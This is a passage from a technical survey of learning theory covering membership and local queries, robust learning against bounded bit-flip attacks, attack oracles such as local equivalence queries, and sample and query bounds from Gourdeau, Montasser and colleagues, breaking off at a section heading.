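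These results are compatible with Lange and Qiao's theorem because queries do not make the new learners faster. Their running times nearly match those of testable learners that use only random examples, and they use queries to turn an improper hypothesis into a proper one. Even without querying the target, a learner can get a proper hypothesis with error at most three times that of the best concept, plus ε. It first learns an improper hypothesis from random examples and then queries that hypothesis.

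### Images that people could not label

Query learning can also fail because nobody can answer the queries. In 1990 Baum and Lang tested a query algorithm for neural networks on artificial targets, where a computer supplied the labels. The algorithm learned randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units, as well as the parity of 200 bits. Ordinary training from random examples was much less successful. When the targets were random networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, 150 hours of this training produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data.

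Two years later Lang and Baum tried the approach on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries, but the attempt failed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that the answers were very inconsistent. Query learners often search near the boundary between two labels, where a correct answer is most informative, but psychologists have found that people are unreliable in those cases.

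Angluin and colleagues studied learning when an adversary chooses a set of inputs on which the oracle gives wrong labels or answers "I don't know". Repeating a query never changes the answer, but equivalence queries remain reliable. Automata are still learnable with wrong answers, because changing the labels of a few strings gives another automaton that is not much larger. But the running time grows with the total length of the strings the adversary chooses, so the guarantee is of little use when a whole region of images has unreliable labels.

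### Queries close to real examples

Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, suggested avoiding meaningless queries by allowing only small changes to training examples. A doctor may be able to make a diagnosis from a real medical record with a few altered entries, but not from a record that an algorithm made up. The radius is the maximum number of the n input bits that a query may change. With radius 0, local queries add nothing to random examples, and with radius n they are ordinary membership queries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every increase in the radius makes some additional class learnable.

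The method that learns noisy parities by flipping single bits needs a radius of only 1. Kushilevitz and Mansour's Fourier search needs a much larger radius because it replaces whole beginnings of strings. Awasthi and colleagues designed algorithms that change only about log n bits.

One of them learns sparse polynomials, which are sums of a few products of bits, such as

f(x) = 3x₁x₂x₅ + x₄.

To test whether some product contains both x₁ and x₂, the learner takes a random example, queries all four settings of these two bits, and computes

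f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

leaving the other bits unchanged. Every term that lacks x₁ or x₂ cancels, which leaves 3x₅. This is non-zero for about half of all uniform examples, so the learner keeps the pair and tries adding a third bit. Testing a set of s bits takes 2^s queries per example, which remains polynomial when s is about log n. The learner can ignore much longer products because they are almost always 0. Under the uniform distribution, a product of 20 bits equals 1 on only one input in a million. Once the learner has a list of possible products, it estimates their coefficients by regression.

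The algorithm learns decision trees of depth O(log n) under *locally smooth* distributions, in which flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor. Small changes to a common input therefore don't produce an extremely rare one. Under the uniform distribution, Awasthi and colleagues can also learn all polynomial-size decision trees in polynomial time and DNF formulas in time n^(O(log log n)), again changing only O(log n) bits. Random examples alone are enough to learn both in time n^(O(log n)), so the gain from local queries is more modest here.

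In agnostic learning, even this gain disappears if the radius is constant. Any class that is agnostically learnable with such queries under the uniform distribution is also agnostically learnable from random examples. The proof uses an error-correcting code to place the original inputs so far apart in a larger space that no query is close to more than one of them. Unrestricted queries do help under the uniform distribution, as Feldman's construction shows, but the learner has to use them to compare inputs that are far apart.

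### When nearby labels add nothing

Without a smooth distribution, local queries can be useless even if all labels are correct. Bary-Weisberg, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved this in *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) by repeating each input bit.

For juntas and decision trees, writing each bit three times makes queries with radius 1 useless. The input 10 becomes 111000, and the new target takes the majority of each bit's copies before computing the old label. If a learner flips one bit and queries 110000, the majority still gives 10, so the answer is the original example's label. A learner without queries could supply this answer itself. With more copies, the argument covers any constant radius.

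For DNF formulas and automata, queries near an example can be useless even at a much larger radius. Suppose each bit of a 100-bit input is repeated 10,000 times, giving a million bits, and the new target labels a string 1 whenever two neighbouring copies of a bit differ. If the learner may flip at most 9,999 bits of an example, it cannot flip all 10,000 copies of any original bit. Every query that changes the example therefore leaves some copies mismatched, and the answer is always 1. L* has no such restriction and can query any string in which all copies of each bit match.

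Bary-Weisberg and colleagues conclude that automata and DNF formulas are learnable with queries of radius n^0.99 only if they are also learnable from random examples alone. Kearns and Valiant's theorem implies that either kind of learner for automata could be used to break RSA. These results concern distribution-free learning, so they don't contradict the algorithms for locally smooth distributions. The repeated data isn't locally smooth, because flipping any single bit produces a string with probability zero.

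Local queries help even without smoothness assumptions if the data contain examples for which small changes to the input affect the label in an informative way. Suppose the target is "(x₁ and x₂) or (not-x₁ and x₃)" and the learner has the positive example 110. Flipping x₁ or x₂ changes the label to 0, but flipping x₃ leaves it at 1. The learner correctly concludes that one of the conjunctions is "x₁ and x₂".

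The positive example 111 leads the learner to a wrong rule. Flipping x₁ makes the first conjunction false but leaves the second true, so the label stays at 1. Only flipping x₂ changes the label, so the learner proposes the rule "x₂" alone. It discards this rule after seeing a fresh example such as 010, which satisfies the rule but has label 0.

Bary-Weisberg and colleagues call an example *evident* if, like 110, it satisfies one conjunction and no single flip switches it to another. If at least a fraction 1/n of the examples satisfying each conjunction are evident, their algorithm learns polynomial-size DNF formulas with queries of radius 1. Without queries, the same task is at least as hard as learning decision trees, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

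## Can labels of points near the data make a classifier robust?

Local label queries seem better suited to robust learning than to ordinary learning, because the learner can ask about the same points an attacker would use. Unless stated otherwise, "robust" here means exact-in-the-ball, so the hypothesis must match the target even at points that an attacker can reach but the distribution D never produces.

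### One flipped bit

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that a learner with only random examples can't be robust against even one flipped bit if it must work for every distribution on bit strings. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain either a single function or two functions that differ on every input, so one labelled example is enough to identify the target.

Any other class contains two concepts that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, the concepts must stop agreeing at some step. For example, "x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ and x₃" both label 000 with 0. They still agree on 100, but on 110 the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Suppose D always produces 100. Every example then has label 0 and fits both concepts, but an attacker who flips the second bit reaches 110, where they differ.

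No hypothesis h can be right about both concepts at that point. In general,

R^E_ρ(c₁, c₂) ≤ R^E_ρ(h, c₁) + R^E_ρ(h, c₂),

because wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, h disagrees with one of them. The left side is 1 in this example. If a coin flip decides which concept is the target, the learner's expected robust risk is therefore at least ½, however many examples it sees.

The argument also works when the distribution can produce every input. Suppose each of the first three bits matches the corresponding bit of 100 with probability 0.999999, and the remaining bits are random. A sample of 10,000 examples then has a 97% chance of containing only strings that begin with 100, and the attacker still succeeds on almost every test input.

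### Uniform inputs and budgets near log n

Under more natural distributions, robust learning depends on how fast the budget grows with n. A class has *robustness threshold* f(n) if a polynomial number of examples is enough against a budget of f(n), but not against any budget that grows faster. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, Gourdeau and colleagues found a threshold of order log n.

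The learner fails against larger attack budgets because a conjunction that is almost never true can still be easy to make true. A conjunction of 2ρ variables is true on one uniform input in 4^ρ, but a typical input has about half of these variables set to 1, and the attacker can set the rest with about ρ flips. With n = 200 and ρ = 20, the learner would need about a trillion examples to see one positive, while the attacker can reach a positive input from more than half of all strings. A learner that has seen only negative examples can't identify the 40 variables that matter. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau's thesis, uses this to prove a lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples for any κ below 2, once ρ is large enough.

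When ρ is log₂ n, 4^ρ is only n², and the usual learner succeeds. This learner deletes every variable that is 0 in a positive example. If the target is short, positive examples are common and the learner identifies the target exactly. If the target is long, the learner may keep extra variables, but its hypothesis is then wrong only on inputs that satisfy the target, which the attacker can rarely reach.

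For n = 200 and ρ = 7, about 20,000 examples identify a target of 10 variables with 99% probability. If the target has 27 variables or more, fewer than 1% of strings are within seven flips of a positive input. Targets of lengths in between need many examples. The guarantee for 26 variables takes more than a billion, although the number is still polynomial in n.

The same threshold holds for locally smooth distributions, which Gourdeau calls log-Lipschitz, and for decision lists. A decision list is a chain of rules such as "if x₁ and not-x₂, output 1; otherwise, if x₃, output 0; otherwise, output 1". Gourdeau's thesis shows that if a learned list's ordinary error is below some polynomial in ε and 1/n, then flipping log n input bits can't raise the error above ε. An ordinary PAC learner is therefore robust to these flips if its target error is set low enough.

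| Class | Distributions | Threshold with random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | all | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | locally smooth | order log n |
| Decision lists with at most k literals per rule | locally smooth | order log n |
| Parities | locally smooth | n |
| Majority functions | uniform | n |
| Halfspaces | locally smooth | at most order log n |

Parities reach the maximum, n, because any two different parities disagree on half of all uniformly distributed inputs. A learned parity with error below 50% must therefore be the target itself, so no attack can make the two differ.

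Most classes do allow small errors, and an attacker with a large budget can magnify them whatever the target is. Gourdeau and colleagues note that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2018 that, under the uniform distribution, an attacker with a budget of order √n can raise the error from 1% to 50%. For n = 200, this takes about 17 flips.

### Where nearby labels help

Local membership queries remove the one-bit obstacle for many classes. The learner can query every point within reach of each example, then choose a concept that fits all the labels. Gourdeau and colleagues showed in 2022 that the sample-size formula for finite classes also holds for robust errors. For conjunctions on 200 bits, a robust risk of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 4,500 examples. If an adversary can flip one bit of each example, the learner needs about 900,000 queries. The method works under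 any distribution.

Labelling every point in each ball soon becomes impractical as the number of allowed flips grows. Allowing three flips takes about six billion queries, and with 20 flips each ball contains about 1.8 × 10²⁷ points.

A learner can identify a parity without this search by flipping each bit of one example in turn to see which bits change the label. These n queries have radius 1 and identify the target under every distribution, so the learner is robust even if the attacker can flip all n bits.

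Nearby labels could also help by making ordinary learning computationally easier. Gourdeau's thesis proves that if two decision trees of polynomial size disagree on few enough inputs under a locally smooth distribution, an attacker who flips log n bits of a random input can rarely reach an input where they disagree. This is because the trees can then differ only at deep leaves. An input reaches a deep leaf only if many of its bits have particular values, and a random input usually has too many of these bits wrong for the attacker to correct. An accurate tree produced by a local-query learner would therefore also be robust to log n flips.

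### Conjunctions that label queries cannot find

For conjunctions with negations, local queries do not raise the threshold. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) label queries are not enough for robust learning when inputs are uniform and the budget ρ is between 2 and n/4. This holds for any query radius and any amount of computing power.

For the proof, we fix two disjoint sets, I₁ and I₂, each containing 2ρ bit positions. The conjunction c₁ includes every variable in I₁, either plain or negated, so it is true when the bits in I₁ match one pattern. The conjunction c₂ does the same for I₂. Each set has 2^(2ρ) possible patterns, so there are 2^(4ρ) pairs of conjunctions. We choose a pair at random, then flip a coin to decide which of its two conjunctions is the target.

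From one input x with label 0, the learner can rule out at most 2^(2ρ+1) pairs (c₁, c₂). Since x has one pattern on I₁ and one on I₂, it can be positive only for the c₁ with the first pattern or the c₂ with the second. Each of these conjunctions occurs in 2^(2ρ) pairs, and in every other pair both conjunctions label x with 0.

The learner receives 2^ρ + 2^(ρ−1) = 3 · 2^(ρ−1) labels in total. The fraction of pairs in which both conjunctions label all these inputs 0 is at least

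1 − 3 · 2^(ρ−1) · 2^(2ρ+1) / 2^(4ρ) = 1 − 3 · 2^(−ρ).

Adaptive queries don't change the count, because as long as every answer is 0, the learner's next query depends only on its random sample and its own coin flips.

For the surviving pairs, the learner has the same information whether the target is c₁ or c₂, so it must treat them alike. But an attacker can easily separate them. With probability at least ½, a random input already matches c₂'s pattern in at least ρ of the 2ρ positions. The attacker flips the others and makes c₂ true. These flips leave I₁ unchanged, so c₁ stays false unless the input satisfied it from the start, which has probability 2^(−2ρ). The two events concern different bits, so

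R^E_ρ(c₁, c₂) ≥ ½ · (1 − 2^(−2ρ)).

Any hypothesis has at least half of this risk on average over the coin flip. Multiplying by the fraction of surviving pairs gives an expected robust risk of at least

¼ · (1 − 3 · 2^(−ρ)) · (1 − 2^(−2ρ)).

This is about 6% for ρ = 2 and approaches 25% as ρ grows. The numbers for n = 200 and ρ = 20 are:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in each conjunction | 2ρ | 40 |
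| Possible pairs | 2^(4ρ) | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Random examples | 2^ρ | 1,048,576 |
| Label queries | 2^(ρ−1) | 524,288 |
| Pairs removed by one negative answer | at most 2^(2ρ+1) | about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Share of pairs removed by all answers | at most 3 · 2^(−ρ) | about 3 in a million |
| Expected robust risk | formula above | at least 24.9% |
| Ordinary error of the always-0 rule | 2^(−2ρ) | about 1 in a trillion |

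Even after more than 1.5 million labels, the learner can't guarantee a robust risk of at most 10% with 90% confidence. That guarantee would imply an expected risk of at most 19%, and the learner's expected risk is higher. The same problem is trivial in ordinary PAC learning, because a classifier that always predicts 0 is almost perfect.

The count supports a stronger bound than the theorem states. With ρ = 20, even 275 billion labels, in any mixture of examples and queries, would leave half of the pairs.

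The radius doesn't matter because a query tests only one pattern on each set, however far it is from the data. Even with unrestricted membership queries, the learner must search for one positive pattern among 2⁴⁰. The attacker doesn't have to search, because the definition of robustness counts every point where the hypothesis and target differ, even if no one could find it.

Under the uniform distribution, the threshold for conjunctions therefore remains of order log n with local membership queries. Larger classes, such as decision lists and halfspaces, contain the same hard conjunctions, so these queries can't raise their thresholds above order log n either.

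### One wrong point in a ball

A learner can fail on singletons even when it knows which ball contains the string labeled 1. Suppose D always produces the same string x, and the target gives label 1 to one unknown string within ρ flips of x. With n = 200 and ρ = 20, there are about 1.8 × 10²⁷ candidates, and each negative answer rules out only one. Until the learner finds the right string, any hypothesis it proposes almost certainly mislabels some string in the ball and so has robust risk 1.

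Gourdeau's thesis proves that, even with label queries, singletons can't be learned robustly and efficiently under every distribution if the attacker's budget ρ grows with the string length n, however slowly. If the learner can only query points within a radius smaller than ρ of its data, even unlimited queries fail, because the singleton's one positive string may be close enough for the attacker to reach but too far for the learner to query.

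The learner would need only one local equivalence query, because the only possible counterexample to the always-0 rule is again the string it is looking for.

Random examples can replace equivalence queries in PAC learning because ordinary error is an average, which a sample can estimate. But an input x counts as a robust error if h is wrong at even one point of the ball around x, which random queries can miss. If the learner queries a million random points from the ball and h is right on all of them, the learner can be 99% confident that h is wrong on fewer than five points in a million. In this ball, that could still be about 8 × 10²¹ points.

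Label queries can rule out an error at an untested point only if the class links that point's label to labels elsewhere. Parities have such links, since the labels of x and its n neighbours determine the label of every other string. For singletons, a label of 0 at one point gives almost no information about the label of another.

### When the original label is the right answer

Constant-in-the-ball robustness makes these queries unnecessary, because every perturbation is supposed to get the label that came with the random example.

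The hard conjunctions become easy under this definition. With ρ = 20, the always-0 rule gives every perturbation the original label for all but about one input in a trillion, even though the attacker can reach points whose true label is 1.

True labels can even lead the learner to a worse classifier. Suppose the target is "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", inputs are uniform and the budget is one flip. One flip can change the target's label if all three bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. This is true of half of all inputs, so the target itself has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 50%. The always-0 rule fails only where the original label is 1, so its risk is 12.5%. A learner that used label queries to identify the target exactly would end up with four times the risk of the always-0 rule.

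If the learner knows which perturbations are allowed, the remaining difficulty is the computation needed to search a large ball for a point where h changes its label. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* proves that robust learning in this case needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors.

### Thresholds that are still unknown

The exact threshold for halfspaces appears to be open. Conjunctions are halfspaces, so the threshold is at most of order log n, but nobody seems to have shown that a learner can reach this threshold for halfspaces in general. Majority functions are also halfspaces, but they give no reason to expect a lower threshold, because learners can identify them exactly under the uniform distribution.

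Later work with similar titles addresses different problems. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), "robustly" refers to noisy labels, not to an attacker changing the test inputs. The algorithm achieves error O(opt^(1/25)) + ε on uniform bit strings, where opt is the error of the best halfspace. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) covers log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, rather than bit strings.

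Gourdeau's thesis also raises the question of whether every PAC learner that needs few examples is automatically robust against log n flips under the uniform distribution. This is false for arbitrary classes. Coding theory provides sparse sets of strings with a member close to every string. For n = 200, one such set contains fewer than one in ten billion strings, yet has a member within seven flips of any input. Suppose the class consists of two functions, one that is always 0 and one that is 1 exactly on this set. A sample of realistic size would almost certainly fit both, but an attacker with seven flips can turn any input into one on which they disagree. The learner can find out which function is correct with one local query, because it knows the set and can ask for the label of the member nearest to a training example. The question remains interesting for natural classes such as halfspaces.

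It is also unclear whether local queries help with monotone conjunctions. A learner with unrestricted membership queries can identify a monotone conjunction exactly by starting from the all-ones string, but a typical 200-bit example is about 100 flips away from that string. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether the number of local queries must still grow exponentially with ρ. Their lower bound for general conjunctions doesn't carry over, because it relies on 2^(2ρ) patterns over the same variables, and without negations those variables give only one.

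## How much does an oracle that returns successful attacks help?

An attack oracle searches the whole ball and returns a point where the hypothesis is wrong, if there is one. Label queries can miss that point when it is the only one in the ball. Local equivalence queries, which are the attack oracle for exact-in-the-ball robustness, make it easy to learn the conjunctions that label queries fail on. This works only if the oracle searches as far as the attacker can reach.

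### An oracle that searches too small a ball

Suppose the oracle's radius λ is smaller than the attacker's budget ρ. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that no learner can then be robust under every distribution, even if the target is a monotone conjunction and the number of queries is unlimited. For the proof, let D always produce the string of n zeros, and flip a coin to choose between two targets:

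c₁ = x₁ and x₂ and … and x_ρ

c₂ = x₁ and x₂ and … and x_ρ and x_(ρ+1)

Making c₁ true takes ρ flips and making c₂ true takes ρ + 1, so both targets label every point in the oracle's ball 0. The oracle therefore gives the same answer for either target, whatever hypothesis the learner submits. But the attacker can flip the first ρ bits to reach a string that c₁ labels 1 and c₂ labels 0. Any hypothesis is wrong on that string for one of the two targets, so the learner's expected robust risk is at least ½, as in the proof for a single flipped bit.

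The argument covers every class with two concepts that agree throughout some ball of radius λ but disagree elsewhere. We can move the centre of the ball one bit at a time towards a point where they disagree, and stop just before the ball includes such a point. The nearest disagreement is then λ + 1 flips from the centre, which is outside the oracle's range but within the attacker's.

This argument does not apply to parities, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* points out. If two parities use different sets of bits, flipping a bit that belongs to only one of the sets changes only one of the two labels, so the parities disagree either before or after the flip. An oracle with radius 1 can therefore return a counterexample to any wrong parity. Each counterexample gives the learner a new linear equation. If the learner always proposes a parity that satisfies the equations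 so far, it identifies the target after at most n counterexamples, even if the attacker can flip all n bits.

A radius larger than ρ can also be a problem, because the oracle may then return counterexamples that no attacker could reach. Gourdeau's thesis reports a case where the larger radius greatly increases the number of queries.

### Counterexamples as online mistakes

When λ = ρ, a query at a training example shows whether the hypothesis has a robust error there. The learner looks for a hypothesis that the oracle confirms at all m training examples. The target is one such hypothesis, so at least one exists. If the sample is large enough, a hypothesis confirmed at every training example will also have few robust errors on new inputs.

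To find one, the learner can use any online learner that makes at most M mistakes, treating each counterexample as a mistake. It cycles through the sample, submitting its current hypothesis at one example after another and updating it after each counterexample, until the oracle has confirmed the same hypothesis at all m examples. Each hypothesis needs at most m queries, and the hypothesis changes at most M times, so the total is at most m(M + 1) queries.

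The smallest possible M is the class's Littlestone dimension, L. Nick Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* achieves it. The algorithm keeps every concept that fits the labels so far. For each input, it divides these concepts into those that output 0 and those that output 1, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension L, because joining their trees under this input would give a tree of depth L + 1. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining concepts by at least 1, so the algorithm makes at most L mistakes. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that about mL queries are enough for robust learning under any distribution.

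For conjunctions on 200 bits, L is at most 201, because the learner that deletes literals makes at most n + 1 mistakes on n bits. Achieving a robust risk of 5% with 99% confidence takes about 4,500 examples, so the bound is about 900,000 queries. The bound does not depend on the attacker's budget.

The standard optimal algorithm may need enormous computation to compare the two groups, but some classes have faster online learners. One such class is halfspaces on bit strings with integer weights whose absolute values, including that of the constant term, sum to at most W. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies or divides weights after each mistake, makes O(W² log n) mistakes on this class. The learner therefore needs at most about m · W² log n local equivalence queries, which is polynomial if W is.

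### Conjunctions with m + 2n queries

For conjunctions, the learner that starts with all 2n literals and deletes the false ones doesn't have to recheck examples that have already passed. In the run below, the target is "x₁ and x₂", n = 4 and the budget is two flips. The sample is 0000 and 0110, both labeled 0.

| Query at | Oracle's answer | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1100 | x₁ and x₂ and not-x₃ and not-x₄ |
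| 0000 | correct in the ball | unchanged |
| 0110 | 1110 | x₁ and x₂ and not-x₄ |
| 0110 | 1111 | x₁ and x₂ |
| 0110 | correct in the ball | unchanged |

Neither training example is positive, but the learner still identifies the target because the oracle supplies the positive strings. The learner's hypotheses are never true where the target is false, and deleting a literal can only make them true on more strings. So once a hypothesis agrees with the target throughout a ball, all later hypotheses agree there too.

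Each counterexample deletes at least one of the 2n literals, and each example needs only one confirmation, so the learner makes at most m + 2n queries, or about 4,900 in the 200-bit case. Each update takes little computation.

Some dependence on n is unavoidable. Gourdeau's thesis considers Littlestone trees whose inputs all lie within distance ρ of the top input. If the deepest such tree has depth d, then for some distribution every robust learner needs at least (d − 1)/2 queries on average. The proof uses a distribution that always produces the top input, so a single error in its ball gives a robust risk of 1. The target is a random leaf, and the oracle returns the highest point on the path to that leaf where the hypothesis is wrong. The learner can't predict which way the path will turn, so on average it is wrong at half of the points on the path. For conjunctions, d is at least n when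 the budget is two or more, so for n = 200 the learner needs at least about 100 queries on average.

### Learning without knowing what attacks are possible

The perfect attack oracle uses the constant-in-the-ball definition and an arbitrary perturbation set U(x). Montasser and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't know U, but that some hypothesis in the class is robustly correct on all the data. Their learner, CycleRobust, goes round the sample in the same way as before. When the oracle returns an attack z on a training example (x, y), CycleRobust gives z to an online learner with the label y, then continues until a full pass produces no attack. It needs

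m = O( (L + log(1/δ)) / ε ) examples and about mL oracle queries.

The learner also has to be robust on fresh examples, although its only information about U comes from the attacks it has received. The online learner changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, so the final predictor depends only on the training examples that were successfully attacked, and there are at most L of these. CycleRobust would have produced the same predictor from these examples alone.

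Now divide the sample into 2L equal blocks. The important examples lie in at most L of them, so the other blocks, at least half of the sample, serve as a test set. A fixed predictor with robust risk above ε passes on m/2 fresh examples with probability at most e^(−εm/2). There are at most 4^L ways to choose L blocks, so the chance that CycleRobust outputs such a predictor is at most

4^L · e^(−εm/2).

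For 1,024 thresholds, L is 10. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 740 examples, and CycleRobust makes at most about 8,000 queries.

An engineer can protect a classifier against several kinds of change at once, such as rotations and small changes in brightness, by calling a separate oracle for each. The method is much less effective if no hypothesis in the class is fully robust. A version based on weighted voting guarantees only that the robust risk is at most twice the best possible, plus ε. To get within ε of the best possible risk, Montasser and colleagues first run CycleRobust on every subset of the sample, which takes about 2^m · L queries.

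### Fewer examples at the price of more queries

For many classes, L is much larger than the VC dimension d. Montasser and colleagues therefore designed a second learner for the case where some hypothesis is fully robust. Its sample size depends on d and the dual VC dimension d* instead of L. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about d · d*²/ε examples.

This learner first runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the sample to get a finite list of predictors. It treats two perturbations of the same example as different kinds only if some predictor on the list labels them differently. To collect one perturbation of each kind, the learner submits an artificial predictor to the oracle. This predictor gives the correct label only to points that the listed predictors label in a pattern already seen, so any attack the oracle returns has a new pattern. The learner repeats this until no attack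 is left. It then has a representative of every kind of perturbation, and it combines predictors from the list into a majority vote that labels all the representatives correctly.

In the 2021 analysis, this takes up to

2^(O(d² · d*² · log² d*)) · L

queries, apart from terms that depend on ε and δ. Even without the constant and the logarithm, d = d* = 5 gives a factor of 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸. In 2026 Montasser reduced the bound to a polynomial in d and d*, times L, by using CycleRobust inside a bagging algorithm, which takes a vote among predictors trained on random resamples.

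### Queries that more data cannot replace

Both bounds still contain the factor L, and for thresholds this dependence is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues place N points on a line. The distribution produces the leftmost point with label 1 half of the time and the rightmost point with label 0 the other half. The attacker can move the leftmost point anywhere up to a hidden boundary, and the rightmost point anywhere beyond it. The learner knows everything except where the boundary is.

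A robust predictor has to output 1 up to the boundary and 0 beyond it. If it is wrong at even one point, an attack succeeds on one of the two examples, so its robust risk is at least 50%. Suppose the learner submits a predictor with the leftmost example. The oracle looks for the nearest point that the predictor labels 0 and returns it if the attacker can reach it. The answer shows only which side of that point the boundary is on, so the learner is limited to a binary search. The Littlestone dimension of N thresholds is about log₂ N, and Montasser and colleagues prove that at least about half that many queries can be necessary, which is about ten for a million thresholds.

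Every class with a large Littlestone dimension L contains a family of at least about log₂ L thresholds. The same argument therefore shows that, for every class, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to log log L. This bound is very weak: for L = 1,000,000, it requires only about two queries. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether every class needs a number of queries proportional to L.

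Even the weak bound is infinite when L is infinite. A class is therefore robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle and an unknown perturbation set U if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. If the learner knows U, a finite VC dimension is enough. Extra training data cannot remove the need for a finite Littlestone dimension when U is unknown, because the lower bounds apply even to a learner that knows the whole distribution.

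### Thresholds on the real line

Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, and local equivalence queries fail on them too. Suppose D always produces the input ½ and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. Each counterexample lies between the proposed threshold and the true one, so it rules out some wrong thresholds but never all of them. After 30 counterexamples that each halve the range of possible thresholds, the learner has narrowed down the true threshold to within a billionth. Its robust risk is still 1, because the attacker can move the input into the gap between the learner's threshold and the true one.

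The problem remains when the data is spread out. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the attacker's budget is 0.1, and the true threshold is near the middle. However narrow the gap between the true and learned thresholds, the attacker can move any input within 0.1 of the gap into it, and about 20% of inputs are that close. To get the robust risk below 20%, the learner has to find the true threshold, a real number, exactly. Gourdeau's thesis proves that for linear classifiers on real inputs, there is a distribution on which every robust learner needs infinitely many queries on average.

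A computer stores real numbers with limited precision. With 64-bit inputs, it can distinguish at most about 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so L is at most about 64.

### Attackers with limited precision

Gourdeau and colleagues restore a finite bound by limiting the attacker's precision τ. The attacker may return z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies inside B_ρ(x) and, throughout that ball, the hypothesis gives one label and the target gives the opposite one. This models an attacker that can't hit very small regions, for example because describing a point in them would take too many digits.

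For thresholds between 0 and B, a counterexample now requires a gap at least 2τ wide between the hypothesis and the target. After k halvings the remaining interval has width about B/2^k, so the mistakes stop when this falls below 2τ. An attacker can force at most

log₂(B/τ) − 1

mistakes, rounded down. For B = 1 and a precision of one millionth, that is 18. An attacker a thousand times more precise can force only ten more.

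For halfspaces, Gourdeau and colleagues use the Perceptron, an online algorithm that keeps a weight vector w and predicts 1 on an input z when w · z is positive. After a mistake on z, it adds z to w if the true label is 1 and subtracts z if it is 0. Suppose no counterexample is longer than B. For simplicity, let the target's boundary pass through the origin, and let a be the unit vector perpendicular to it that points to the side labelled 1.

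Every counterexample lies at least τ from the boundary, so each update raises w · a by at least τ. The update also raises |w|² by at most B², because the prediction for z was wrong. After M mistakes,

Mτ ≤ w · a ≤ |w| ≤ B√M, and therefore M ≤ B²/τ².

With B = 1 and τ = 0.01, this allows up to 10,000 mistakes, while thresholds allow only five. The learner needs on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples and at most about B²/τ² times as many queries.

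The result holds only against attackers with the same limit. The hypothesis can still be wrong in a strip thinner than 2τ, where a more precise attacker would succeed. For some classes, the assumption rules out every attack. On bit strings, every ball of radius 1 contains points with both labels under any parity that uses at least one bit. An attacker with τ = 1 therefore cannot return any counterexamples to a parity hypothesis, and robust learning becomes ordinary PAC learning.

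### Attack programs that miss

A program that searches for attacks can fail to find one that exists. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on neural networks, changes the input in small steps that increase the classifier's loss and keeps the result within the permitted set. It can end at a correctly classified point even though the set contains a misclassified one. If this failure is counted as proof of robustness, CycleRobust can stop with a predictor that is not robust even on the training examples.

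Local equivalence queries are even harder to imitate, because a program needs the target's label at every point it tries. For handwritten digits, it would have to detect when a changed six has really become a nine.

Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect attacks. Let A(h, (x, y)) be the input that a program A produces when it attacks the predictor h on the example (x, y). The learner then aims for a small value of

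err_A(h) = Pr [ h( A(h, (x, y)) ) ≠ y ],

the chance that the same program succeeds against the final predictor on a fresh example. The learner runs the program on one new example after another and updates an online learner after each successful attack. It stops when the current predictor has survived about (1/ε) · ln(L/δ) attacks in a row. A predictor with err_A above ε is unlikely to last that long, and the online learner produces at most L + 1 predictors. For L = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the learner stops after about 140 consecutive failed attacks, and needs at most about 1,500 attacks in all.

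This guarantee assumes that some hypothesis in the class withstands the attack program completely, and it applies only to that program. At the extreme, a program that always returns the original input would make every accurate classifier look robust. A program's success also depends on the predictor it attacks, so the learner may end up with a predictor that is hard for this program to attack but easy for another. Montasser and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who showed that other attacks can easily defeat classifiers trained to resist a specific one.

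A learner that keeps updating after deployment can limit the number of successful attacks, even if the attacker changes its method or knows the current predictor. Suppose the learner gets the correct label after each successful attack and passes the attacked input and its label to the standard optimal algorithm. Every successful attack is then an online mistake, so there can be at most L of them. As before, this bound assumes that some hypothesis in the class is robust to all permitted perturbations. It doesn't limit the damage from each successful attack, and it requires someone to notice the attacks and supply the correct labels.

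Adversarial training has neither guarantee. It repeatedly attacks the same training examples and fits the model to the results, usually without requiring the final model to withstand many attacks in a row on fresh examples. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues found that neural networks trained this way can resist PGD on their training data but fail against it on new data, which Montasser describes as severe overfitting.

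## How often must a learner call a solver for robust training?

Overfitting of this kind can happen even when robust training works perfectly. Suppose robustness is constant-in-the-ball, and the learner knows the perturbation set U(x) of every input x and can call the robust training oracle, which finds the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors on a sample. A learner that calls this oracle once on all its data and outputs the resulting hypothesis can still do badly on new inputs. It may have to call the oracle on several samples and combine the hypotheses, and the number of calls it needs can be as large as the dual VC dimension d*.

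### Why a single call can fail

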